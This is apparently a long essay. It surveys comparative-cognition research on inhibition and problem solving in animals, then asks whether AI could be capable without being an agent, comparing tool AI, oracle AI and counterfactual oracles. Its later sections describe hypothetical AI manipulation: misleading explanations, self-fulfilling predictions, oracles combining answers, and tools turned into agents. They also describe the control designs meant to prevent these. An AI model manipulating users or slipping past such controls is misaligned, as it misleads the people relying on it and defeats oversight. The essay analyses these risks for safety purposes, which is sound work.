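Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the data to test whether each group of animals had done better than chance. On the A-not-B task, only the anthropoids (monkeys and apes) had, while lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds had not. A-not-B scores also correlated significantly with brain size among anthropoids (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). On the cylinder task, however, the groups did not differ significantly, and carnivores did at least as well as anthropoids.

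Dunbar and Shultz conclude that the two tasks measure different things. They think the A-not-B task requires an animal to keep two versions of the world in mind, the present one and a past or possible one, whereas the cylinder task mainly tests whether the animal understands physical obstacles. They base this partly on a factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. In data on seven primate species, the A-not-B task fell into one group with a delayed-reward task, and three tasks that involved reaching past barriers or choosing among cups fell into another.

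Their analysis narrows the claim that larger brains bring more inhibition, but it doesn't show that only anthropoids have the ability. A factor analysis of five tasks needs far more than seven data points to be stable. The A-not-B data on other animals are also thin, because MacLean and colleagues gave the task to only four of their seven bird species and gave each animal a single test trial. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for related species' tendency to resemble each other, arguing that earlier analyses had found no such effect. The original paper also reports a link between brain size and performance among non-primates, both on the cylinder task and on a combined score.

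Training also affects performance. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025), a review of 143 papers, describes an experiment by Jelbert and colleagues with New Caledonian crows. Crows trained to follow food moved by a person's hand did about as well on the A-not-B task as non-human primates, and better than crows trained on an unrelated task. So some birds may fail because they don't follow the experimenter's hand, which comes more naturally to animals with hands.

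Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge that cuttlefish do well when they must wait for a better reward or reach for the smaller of two rewards to get the larger. They class such skills as useful for foraging and therefore widespread. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that only anthropoids can give up a reward now for a better one later, because they count delayed-reward tasks as measures of that ability.

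### Crows that match apes and parrots that don't

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with 25 birds of the crow family. The ravens took the food without touching the tube in all trials, the jackdaws in 97% and the New Caledonian crows in 92%. In the 2014 study, chimpanzees scored 100%, orangutans 99%, bonobos 95% and gorillas 94%. A chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's, so absolute brain size can't explain performance across birds and mammals together. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* adds a counterexample from a bird much smaller than a raven.

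When the researchers combined their crows with the seven bird species from the 2014 study, however, larger-brained birds did better on the cylinder task. Audet and colleagues found no such relationship. Their birds weighed 85 grams at most, so their brain sizes varied less than in a sample that runs from zebra finches to ravens, and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. But they did find a link between brain size and puzzle solving in the same narrow range.

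Some of the low scores in the 2014 study may reflect inexperience with transparent surfaces. Zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange-winged amazons all improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning. The crows, which already had experience with such surfaces, did not improve.

Parrots should do as well as crows on tests of self-control, because their brains are as large, their neurons are similarly dense, and they match crows and apes in many tests of physical and social reasoning. They can also wait for a better reward. In an exchange task, for example, an animal can trade a piece of food for something better if it holds the food for some time without eating it. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) lists such experiments with Goffin's cockatoos, keas and African grey parrots.

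Parrots, though, did poorly on the cylinder task. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, tested 38 birds of four species, which scored 45% on average. Blue-headed macaws scored 33%, African greys 34%, blue-throated macaws 51% and great green macaws 59%. Inexperience with transparent surfaces does not explain the low scores, since all the birds had spent two months working with people through a Plexiglas panel.

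Part of the problem was the scoring. Parrots explore with their beaks, and some touched the tube well away from the food. When the researchers counted only touches directed at the food as errors, the great green macaws rose to 77% and the blue-throated macaws to 67%. The African greys stayed at 35%. So curiosity may account for many of the macaws' errors, but not for those of the greys, a species that is known for waiting well. (The greys at the cylinder were all a year old, and older birds might have done better.)

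Capuchin monkeys show the opposite pattern. They scored 96% on the cylinder task, about as high as the apes, but did worse than chimpanzees on a delay task that Beran describes. In that task, the animal first chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. If it chooses the larger one, pieces of food pile up within its reach until it eats one. Capuchins often chose the larger reward but ate before all the food had arrived, while chimpanzees more often waited for all of it.

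These results fit poorly with the idea that waiting for a better reward builds on the simpler skill of stopping a movement. Either an animal can wait without being good at stopping itself, or the cylinder task is a poor test of stopping. The parrot study's title leaves both possibilities open, since it includes the question of whether the task measures stopping poorly.

How long an animal waits for a larger reward may depend as much on its body as on its mind. Beran summarises a comparison by Stevens of 13 primate species. Species waited longer if they had larger bodies, larger brains, longer lives and larger home ranges, which Stevens combined into one measure. Brain size relative to body size did not predict waiting. Small animals burn energy faster, so a delay is harder on them, and a marmoset that takes the food at once may be making the better choice for an animal its size.

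### Grackles that switch but don't invent

Great-tailed grackles are among the fastest birds at reversal learning. They have also spread far north from Central America, mostly by following farms and towns, so they are a natural species in which to look for a link between flexibility and success. *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* (Logan, 2016) found no significant correlation between the reversal scores of eight wild-caught grackles and any of five other traits: exploration, risk aversion, fear of new objects, persistence, and the number of different movements a bird tried on an unfamiliar apparatus.

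With eight birds, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so Logan could have missed any relationship that wasn't very strong. The grackles' failures are more informative, because none of the birds worked out how to pull up food on a string or use a stick as a tool, even after a person had demonstrated the stick. At least in these tests, the species is poor at inventing solutions despite being fast at switching.

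Logan also reviews earlier work on reversal learning and problem solving within species. Four studies found no correlation between the two abilities, and in two others the animals that learned fastest were slower to reverse. These studies vary in species and method, but their results are consistent with the finding in passerines that flexible control and puzzle solving don't rise together.

### What an inhibition score measures

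All of these comparisons assume that a test measures the same ability in every species, and that different inhibition tests measure roughly the same thing. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017), in *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, checked the second assumption in 67 pet dogs, using five tests:

- a transparent box with one open side;
- a row of three cups in which the dog had to skip the empty one in the middle;
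- a buzzer that opened a box of food but stood in the opposite direction from it;
- a delayed reward;
- reversal learning.

A dog's score on one test did not predict its score on another. The researchers found three patterns in the detailed behaviour, which they labelled persistency, compulsivity and decision speed, but none of these is a general ability to hold back. Only 35 dogs completed all five tests, so weak correlations could have gone unnoticed, but several other studies of dogs have also found no correlations.

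Brucks and colleagues point out that if inhibition tests measure different things, researchers may find a positive or a negative link between inhibition and problem solving depending on which test they use. Audet and colleagues used one inhibition test, the cylinder, so their null result applies to that test and perhaps not to inhibition in general.

Even the same test can give very different scores. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, gave eight cats ten trials with each of four cylinders. The cats succeeded in 98.75% of trials with a large glass cylinder, about as well as apes and ravens. They succeeded in 73.75% with a small plastic one, which would put them behind dogs and wolves. The cats could fit their heads into the large cylinder but had to fish the food out of the small one with a paw.

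Further experiments with seven of the cats tested the possible causes separately. The cats went round a transparent screen without touching it in 47% to 63% of trials when the food touched the back of the screen, and in at least 95% when the food was 4.5 centimetres behind it. A wider opening also helped, but the length of the screen made no clear difference. Experimenters adjust their cylinders to each species, but nobody knows which cylinder for a cat is equivalent to which cylinder for a chimpanzee. A ranking of species by cylinder score therefore partly reflects how well the cylinder suited each species.

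Loyant and colleagues list other influences on task performance. Hungry animals find it harder to hold back from food. Pheasants do better at the cylinder task after experience with transparent surfaces, and shelter dogs do worse than pet dogs on the A-not-B task. Great apes score near the top on both tasks, but they succeed in only about 24% of trials when they have to open one of two swinging doors to avoid knocking the food away. If apes had a strong general ability to inhibit the obvious response, changing the apparatus should not affect their success that much.

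The reviewers also describe a reanalysis of the 2014 data by Völter and colleagues. Scores on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks had correlated strongly across the 36 species, but Völter and colleagues found no correlation across individual animals. One reason may be that a single A-not-B trial is a poor measure of an individual, whereas the average over a species is more informative. Another is that species may differ in something other than inhibition that helps with both tasks, such as being used to human hands and containers.

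### How noise can hide a correlation

Two tests can measure the same ability and still barely correlate if both contain a lot of noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the animals. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no noise, and a reliability of 0 means that they contain nothing else. The correlation that a researcher should expect to see is

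observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose, for illustration, that inhibition and problem solving have a true correlation of 0.5, and that the tests have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The expected measured correlation is 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.21. In a sample of 15, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study that size would detect the relationship only about one time in nine.

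Species averages are more reliable than single scores because the luck and moods of individual animals tend to cancel out. If differences between species account for 30% of the variation in individual scores on one test and 60% on the other, averages over 13 animals per species have reliabilities of about 0.85 and 0.95. The expected correlation then rises to 0.45, which is a large improvement but still short of 0.51. Even if both tests were perfect, a study of 15 species would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time. For the comparison between passerine species, the small number of species is a bigger problem than noisy tests.

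The comparison between individual passerines is more informative. With about 200 birds, a correlation of 0.14 or more is statistically significant, so a study would usually detect an expected correlation of 0.21. Audet and colleagues found no consistent relationship between puzzle solving and the other tests among individuals either, which counts against a strong link unless the tests are even less reliable than in the example. They may be, because Loyant and colleagues report that the same animal often scores inconsistently when inhibition tests are repeated. For example, New Zealand robins that took the cylinder task twice within about a year did not keep their ranking.

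Averaging can't remove an error that all members of a species share. If sparrows have never encountered a transparent surface, the average score of a hundred sparrows will be too low by as much as the score of one.

Psychologists who study people have the same difficulty, although they can run hundreds of trials per person. Two standard measures of inhibition are the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word, and the flanker task, in which they respond to a central symbol while ignoring its neighbours. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* lists 12 publications that correlated scores on the two tasks, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.23. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (2026) warns against concluding that the tasks have nothing in common. Each score is a difference between two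 conditions, and such differences are known to be unreliable.

### Evidence for a shared ability

Miller and colleagues cite work by Beran and Hopkins that links self-control to general intelligence in chimpanzees, as other studies have done in people. Self-control here means waiting for a better reward, which is a form of inhibition that involves a decision. This fits with the capuchin and parrot findings. If waiting and stopping a movement are different skills, waiting could be tied to intelligence even if scores on the cylinder task, which measures stopping a movement, are not.

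Loyant and colleagues also cite several studies of magpies, dogs, chimpanzees and tamarins in which animals with better inhibition were better at solving problems. Australian magpies from larger groups did better at both the cylinder task and reversal learning, and birds that took these tests when young performed similarly as adults. In a study of 552 dogs, scores on the cylinder and two detour tasks were correlated, unlike in Brucks and colleagues' sample of 67. Sample size could account for the difference, since 67 dogs may be too few to detect a weak correlation.

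Such correlations don't show that inhibition helps animals solve problems. A third factor could improve both, and attention is an obvious candidate, since a distracted animal will do badly on almost any test. To find out whether problem-solving skill depends on inhibition, researchers would have to improve animals' inhibition and see whether they became better at solving problems.

The most careful evidence on individual differences comes from great apes. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* reports repeated tests of the same animals on five tasks: following another's gaze, comparing quantities, making two kinds of inference about hidden food, and waiting for a better reward. According to Loyant and colleagues, who describe the project, the apes took the tests every two weeks for 18 months. Differences between individuals were mostly stable, and the abilities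 were systematically related. This is what we would expect if apes that reason well also tend to wait well, but five tasks may be too few to distinguish a general ability from several overlapping ones.

The researchers also tried a task in which the apes had to switch from one rule to another. It would have been the project's most direct measure of flexible control, but its scores were neither stable nor reliable.

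## How far does the animal evidence carry over to machines?

Some species are good at puzzles without being especially good at inhibition or switching. It is tempting to conclude that a machine could likewise solve problems without being an agent, but this conclusion needs four premises:

1. Across species, problem-solving skill varies at least partly independently of inhibition and flexible control.
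2. An animal with weak inhibition and flexible control has less agency.
3. If a mind can have less agency without losing problem-solving skill, it can also have none.
4. What is possible for animal minds is possible for machines.

The studies of passerines and grackles give some support to the first premise, but they were too small and noisy to rule out a moderate link. The rest of the argument has more serious problems.

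### Poor control and absent goals

A dog that runs into a transparent barrier on its way to food has failed to inhibit an obvious response, but it clearly wants the food. Hunger makes animals worse at holding back, so wanting the food more can lower an inhibition score. An animal with weak inhibition may plan less well, and so score lower on one of Dung's dimensions of agency, but it can still pursue goals impulsively.

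*Dissociable behavioural signatures of co-existing impulsivity and apathy in decision-making* (Petitet, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that among 60 healthy adults, those who scored as more impulsive on questionnaires also scored as somewhat more apathetic, with a correlation of 0.33. The study was testing whether the two traits are opposite ends of one scale, from too much action to too little, as psychologists have often treated them.

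The participants then watched a traffic light and squeezed a grip sensor when the light turned green. The reward shrank so fast that they had to start squeezing before they saw the green light to win the most, but squeezing too early cost them five pence. Impulsive people tended to squeeze early regardless of the size of the reward, and they earned more overall. Apathetic people earned about as much as others, but their grip force increased less with larger rewards.

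Poor restraint is different from weak motivation, though one person can have both. The impulsive participants' timing did not adapt to the reward, which makes that part of their behaviour look more like habit, but they were still playing for money. Similarly, an AI agent that took the first available route to its goal, without checking for side effects, would do badly on a test of inhibition. That result should not reassure its developers, because the agent might do damage before anyone could intervene.

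### Can a mind solve problems with no agency at all?

The species comparisons cannot show whether problem-solving is possible without agency, because every animal in them was already acting to feed itself. Audet and colleagues, for example, fasted their birds overnight so that the birds would work for food. Such comparisons can show only whether problem-solving ability depends on traits that differ between the animals.

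Some patients with brain injuries come closer to the missing case. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed a 26-year-old man, LD, after a heroin overdose and cardiac arrest. The lack of oxygen had damaged his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. When left alone, he didn't speak or start any activity, and when asked, he described complete mental emptiness.

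Yet 15 months after the injury, LD scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern-completion test of reasoning with an average score of 100. By 36 months, his ratings for loss of drive had improved by about 75%, and he was choosing films and going shopping by himself. His matrices score was then 92, so recovering his drive had not made him better at these puzzles. He also remained poor at flexible control, finding two of the rules in a card-sorting test at 15 months and three at 36, while healthy people usually find about five.

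LD is a single patient with widespread damage, and even he kept some agency. He could raise his voice on request and work through a test an examiner gave him. In Dung's terms, he had lost most of his autonomy but could still pursue a goal someone else supplied. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients who know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin.

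LD had also learned to reason during 26 years of ordinary life. His case suggests that a mind can keep much of its problem-solving skill after losing nearly all initiative, but it doesn't show that a mind could acquire the skill with so little initiative.

### How control built up in evolution

In evolution, goals seem to have come before sophisticated problem solving. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (Tomasello, 2024) starts from feedback control. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. An animal pursuing a goal likewise compares its situation with the one it wants and acts to reduce the difference. This is useful when the environment is unpredictable. Reflexes such as swallowing don't need this comparison, because the situations that require them are predictable enough for natural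 selection to have built in the response.

Tomasello proposes four stages on the evolutionary line to humans. Each adds a new form of control.

| Form of agency | First appeared in | Model species | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | A control loop that decides whether or not to act. The only form of inhibition is to freeze. |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | An executive tier that imagines possible actions, chooses between them and suppresses the others in advance. |
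| Rational, or metacognitive | Early great apes | Chimpanzees | A second tier that monitors the first and reconsiders decisions in light of new information. |
| Socially normative, or shared | Early humans | Humans | Joint goals, with partners and groups regulating each other through commitments and norms. |

Part of the evidence comes from human infants, who Tomasello thinks pass through similar stages. At eight months, an infant will lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it. But in the A-not-B task, which uses two cloths, infants don't reliably search under the right one until about 11 months. Tomasello thinks this is because the infant now has to choose between options rather than just decide to act, and that choosing requires an executive tier.

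Results from other species fit Tomasello's timeline poorly. He places the executive tier in the first mammals, but rodents and lemurs did no better than chance on the A-not-B task in Dunbar and Shultz's analysis. Those data are thin, but ravens are also a problem. They almost never touch the transparent cylinder, so if avoiding it requires an executive tier, that tier either evolved more than once or is older than mammals. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* also objects that many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways, and that strict boundaries between the stages are hard to draw.

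The order of the stages matters more for separability than their dates, because in Tomasello's model the higher tiers supervise a system that already pursues goals. A lizard can therefore have agency with little problem-solving skill, but no animal has executive control without goals. If he is right, animals offer no example of problem-solving capability without agency.

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from this sequence. In his 2022 book, *The Evolution of Agency*, he identifies attention as the main difference between living agents and existing machines. An animal flexibly attends to whatever might help or hinder its goals, and its perception is closely linked to its actions. Tomasello's advice is about making machines resemble people, though, and a system like AlphaFold can predict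 protein structures without these features.

### Acting as a way of learning

Chai and Railton think intelligence and agency evolved together because acting is a way of learning. An animal that corrected its expectations after acting on them could solve more problems and survive in more environments, where it met new problems to learn from. Inborn responses require less thought and work well in recurring circumstances, but they don't adapt to new ones.

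This is a plausible account of animals, but part of the link comes from how Chai and Railton think about problem solving. They hold that continual adjustment to feedback is part of what makes a system's problem-solving ability its own, rather than the result of chance or outside help. By that standard, a fixed model that never learned from its own results would hardly count as a problem-solver, even if all its answers were right. It would count if capability meant finding correct solutions.

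A more important difference is that machines can learn from what others have done. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, so it didn't have to act to obtain that evidence itself. Chai and Railton note that language models, which mostly predict text, have begun to generalise to new tasks. They see this as a growing degree of autonomy, because the outputs depend less on the specific content of the training data. But a model can generalise beyond its data without wanting anything to happen.

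Their argument is stronger where no useful record exists. A household robot looking for milk in an unfamiliar fridge cannot look up the milk's location. It has to open the door and move things aside, or ask someone else to do so.

### Prediction first, control afterwards

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how language models acquire control and prediction in the opposite order from animals. Even the bacterium *E. coli* controls its movement by feedback, steering towards higher concentrations of useful chemicals. Nervous systems later evolved layers of prediction that helped animals choose better actions. Language models learn to predict text first, and developers add control afterwards.

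Developers usually do this with a scaffold. The scaffold carries out the actions the model writes and determines what the model can remember, which tools it may use, when it stops and what happens after an error. The paper calls the boundary between model and scaffold the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body.

A language model can write out plans, compare options and criticise its own answers, much as an animal with what Tomasello calls executive and metacognitive tiers might. In animals, those tiers were built on simple goal pursuit, but a language model did not have to start there, so the order found in animals does not hold for every mind. This difference is useful to developers because they can take away a model's tools and still ask it questions, whereas a rat's problem-solving skill is unusable if the rat cannot act.

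A pretrained model can start with so much competence because it learns from text in which people wrote down solutions and corrected mistakes that they had discovered by acting. It therefore gains some of the results of human agency without having acted itself, though this doesn't show that its abilities could have arisen in a world without agents.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), gives another reason not to treat language models as animals. Animals evolved under pressure to survive, and they needed general abilities because failing at almost any task could kill them. Language models learn first by imitating human text, then from rewards for completing tasks and pressure to please users. This gives less reason to expect an inborn drive for self-preservation in a machine. But Karpathy also notes that language models learn from human writing, which is itself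 a product of animal intelligence, so they might pick up human-like goals from it.

The reversal does not show that the model on one side of the cut lacks goals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* states explicitly that the cut describes how a deployed system is arranged, regardless of how the model was trained. A model trained by reinforcement learning can use the same scaffold as a pure predictor. If it had learned to pursue goals, removing its tools would not remove those goals, and it could still influence people through its advice.

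The reversal also doesn't show how capable a system can become while control stays outside the model, and the paper leaves open whether there is a limit. It warns that a model trained on records of other people's actions may talk fluently about how to do something but misjudge whether it will work in a particular environment. Feedback from its own actions could correct this, and the paper predicts that developers will move more control into models for that reason. But it points out that much of the brain's organisation reflects limits on energy and the way brains develop, so a machine may not need to copy that organisation to be generally intelligent.

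The animal evidence doesn't directly show whether capability and agency can be separated in machines. A link between them in animals might come from how animals learn, and a separation might depend on features of brains that machines don't share.

### Testing machines like animals

The methods of comparative cognition carry over better than its results. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that these methods can help researchers avoid both underrating and overrating machines.

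A test can make an animal or a machine look less capable than it is. Dogs did badly when an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container to a new hiding place, left the reward there and showed them the empty container. The container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of objects they can't see. Similarly, language models have made mistakes with large numbers because of how their software splits text into chunks. Splitting numbers into groups of digits from right to left can greatly improve their arithmetic.

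The opposite mistake is to credit a system with an ability it lacks. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising. Some image-recognition programs match people at identifying objects, but fail when an image is changed in ways too small for a person to see, because they rely on superficial textures and patterns.

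Both mistakes could affect a test of agency. A model might fail an inhibition task because the instructions or scaffold don't suit it, just as a small plastic cylinder doesn't suit a cat. It might also pass a devaluation test without having a goal. If an experimenter tells a language model that a food has become poisonous, the model may stop choosing it only because a person in such a story would. Researchers would have to vary the wording and the scaffold, and use outcomes whose value the model cannot infer from familiar stories. Even then, passing one test would be weak evidence until they had ruled out simpler explanations.

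### The one species that mattered

Some people who worry about AI accept that most capable systems might lack agency, but don't think this is reassuring. They imagine aliens who visit the early Earth, find almost no animals that make far-reaching plans, and conclude that evolution is harmless. The aliens are wrong, because evolution later produces humans.

The objection is right that the most agentic system matters more here than the average one. Suppose each new AI system has a 0.1% chance of being a dangerous agent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* systems is dangerous is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 10% for 100 systems and 63% for 1,000. Real systems are not independent, because many share the same underlying model, but the chance that at least one is dangerous can still be high when the average chance is low.

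The animal evidence is less helpful for judging which AI systems would be dangerous. By the definition used here, most animals have some agency, and chimpanzees have all three of Tomasello's individual forms. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that human culture also required the ability to form joint goals, commit to one another and enforce norms, which lets each generation build on the tools and knowledge of the last. Other researchers argue that great apes may share some of these abilities. If Tomasello is right, though, the danger from AI agents would depend both on how agentic each one is and on how well they cooperate.

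People also decide which AI systems to build, whereas nobody decided which animals would evolve. No harmless species on the early Earth could have stopped harmful ones from evolving, but a non-agentic design could lead developers not to build agents. For that to happen, the design would have to be good enough for developers to choose it over an agent, or governments would have to stop them from building agents.

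## Which designs aim at capability without agency?

Researchers have proposed four alternatives to building an agent: tool AI, oracle AI, AI services and the intelligence forklift. They differ in where the goal comes from and who acts on the result.

Suppose a team wants a drug for a disease in which an overactive enzyme slowly scars the kidneys. An agent AI would take finding the drug as its goal. It would design molecules, order them from suppliers, test them in an automated laboratory, and continue until one worked. The four alternatives divide this work differently.

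| Design | What it searches | What it scores | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Possible treatments and ways to develop them | Predicted success at whatever the team asked for | The team, after reading the plan |
| Oracle AI | Possible answers to the team's question | Expected accuracy of the answer | The team, which chooses the question and what to do with the answer |
| AI services | Each service searches its own field, such as molecules or ways to make them | A separate measure for each service, such as how tightly a molecule binds to the enzyme | Scientists, funders, regulators and doctors at different stages |
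| Intelligence forklift | The predictor proposes likely continuations, and its user does any further searching | The predictor scores probability, and its user scores usefulness | Whoever uses the predictor, which may be a person or an agent |

### Tool AI

The idea of a tool AI goes back to a conversation and emails between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky sketches the tool as a short program:

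1. Turn the user's request into a function that scores outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of every available action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with predictions for different times and conditions.

A year later, Karnofsky compared tools and agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including A's probable outcome and which other actions scored well.

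For the kidney disease, A could be the development of a particular molecule, P the number of patients whose kidneys stop deteriorating, and D the published research. If the team worried about liver damage, it could add a constraint and rerun the calculation. The tool would not collect more data on its own. If another experiment would help, the tool would recommend it, and people would decide whether to run it.

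In Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", the user supplies the goal for one calculation. The program has no goal of its own that its report could advance, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception. He also thought, without being highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any of them. If so, programmers could leave out the step that executes them.

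People can still do harm by carrying out a bad plan. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and gets two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases. Anyone who read the first plan would reject it, so displaying plans gives some protection, but people might still carry out a plan whose harm is not obvious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute raised this problem in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer, and nobody could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Researchers can now check a predicted shape with a separate system such as AlphaFold, but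 the shape doesn't tell them whether the protein will harm patients ten years later.

Asking for an understandable explanation raises another problem, because the program then needs a criterion for choosing explanations. Yudkowsky adapts a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The prediction is accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead chose explanations by how good their outcomes were, it might tell people something false because believing it would lead them to do what scored well.

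Karnofsky answers that a tool should present its results in a standard way, as a map application does, without optimising its explanations at all. This works well for a route, but a plan to develop a drug contains thousands of details, and something has to select the ones that people see. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary might omit a drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. A fixed template would remove the incentive to persuade, but it would miss any risk that its designers had not thought to include.

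Regulators require trials before doctors can prescribe a new drug, and a trial can reveal that a molecule is toxic even if nobody understands why the program chose it. Many other plans, such as a reform of the banking system, are much harder to test on a small scale first.

Tallinn worried instead that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by acting on its answers and asking again. His example was a program that kept asking the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, though he was not certain that a system limited to sending data could accomplish as much as a well-funded person. He also called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. His proposal was meant to prevent a system from pursuing its own aims, and it did little to guard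 against people with bad aims.

Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because nearly all existing software consisted of tools. Yudkowsky replied that people mainly notice the software they interact with and tend to overlook software that acts without their approval, such as the programs that reallocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mixture.

Companies have since built agents deliberately, so anyone who wants them to build tools instead now has to persuade them to change course. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, have called on developers to build tools rather than autonomous general systems. One reason for concern is that a trained system finds its own way to reach a goal, so its developers cannot reliably predict what it will do. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine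 high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

This idea of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's. A program that designed molecules for a single enzyme and tested them in its own laboratory would be an agent by the definition used here. But because it would lack generality, it could be acceptable to someone mainly concerned about the combination of all three properties.

### Oracle AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, find that controlling even a system that only answers questions presents considerable challenges.

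Karnofsky distinguished oracles from tools by what drives them, though the two may look the same from the outside. Writers on oracles usually imagined a system with its own goal, and people either confined the system or designed it to want to answer helpfully. A tool would have no such goal. For the kidney disease, the team might ask an oracle how many of 100 patients would improve on a certain compound, and the oracle would choose the answer it expected to earn the highest reward.

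An oracle's answers can cause problems because they affect what people do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, it might predict that a company will abandon a compound. Investors would read the prediction and withdraw their money, forcing the company to abandon it.

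Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove this incentive with a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. It works as follows:

1. The team asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. Occasionally, say once in 100 times, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
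3. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards.

Let F be the number of patients who improve and o the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. One suitable reward is

R = −I × (F − o)²

The oracle loses nothing when people read its answer, however wrong it is, so only the hidden cases affect its choice. Its expected reward is

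E[R] = −Pr(hidden) × E[(F − o)² | hidden]

The expected reward is highest when o equals the average value of F that the oracle expects if nobody reads the answer. Suppose it thinks that 20 and 40 improved patients are equally likely in that case. An answer of 30 will be wrong by 10 either way, so the expected squared error is 100. An answer of 40 will be either exactly right or wrong by 20, so the expected squared error is 200. The oracle does best to answer 30. It cannot gain by influencing anyone, because people see the answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

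Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from cases where its predictions were hidden from people. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its predictions remained wrong when people read them.

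For example, consider a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once people read this, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An ordinary oracle rewarded for being right would predict 10.5, which would be perfectly accurate only because reading it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids choosing a prediction that makes itself true, but it describes a world in which nobody has taken its advice.

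The design also requires real tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. If the team asked separately about 1,000 compounds and hid 1% of the answers, it would have to test about ten randomly chosen compounds. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve giving them to patients, so the team would probably have to ask about laboratory results instead. The team also must not put the same question to another oracle after hiding an answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

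Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. With a list of 32 compounds, each answer conveys five bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. The team could test the selected compound alongside a random one from the list and reward the oracle based on the difference in results. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the same method for choosing research projects to fund.

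People read these answers, so the questions should be ones whose best answer doesn't change when someone reads it. A double-blind trial of the compounds would help with that. But the oracle could not propose a molecule that wasn't already on the list. Two such oracles could together convey ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 compounds. They might also combine answers that are safe separately but dangerous together, unless the team checks and rewards one oracle's answer before running the other.

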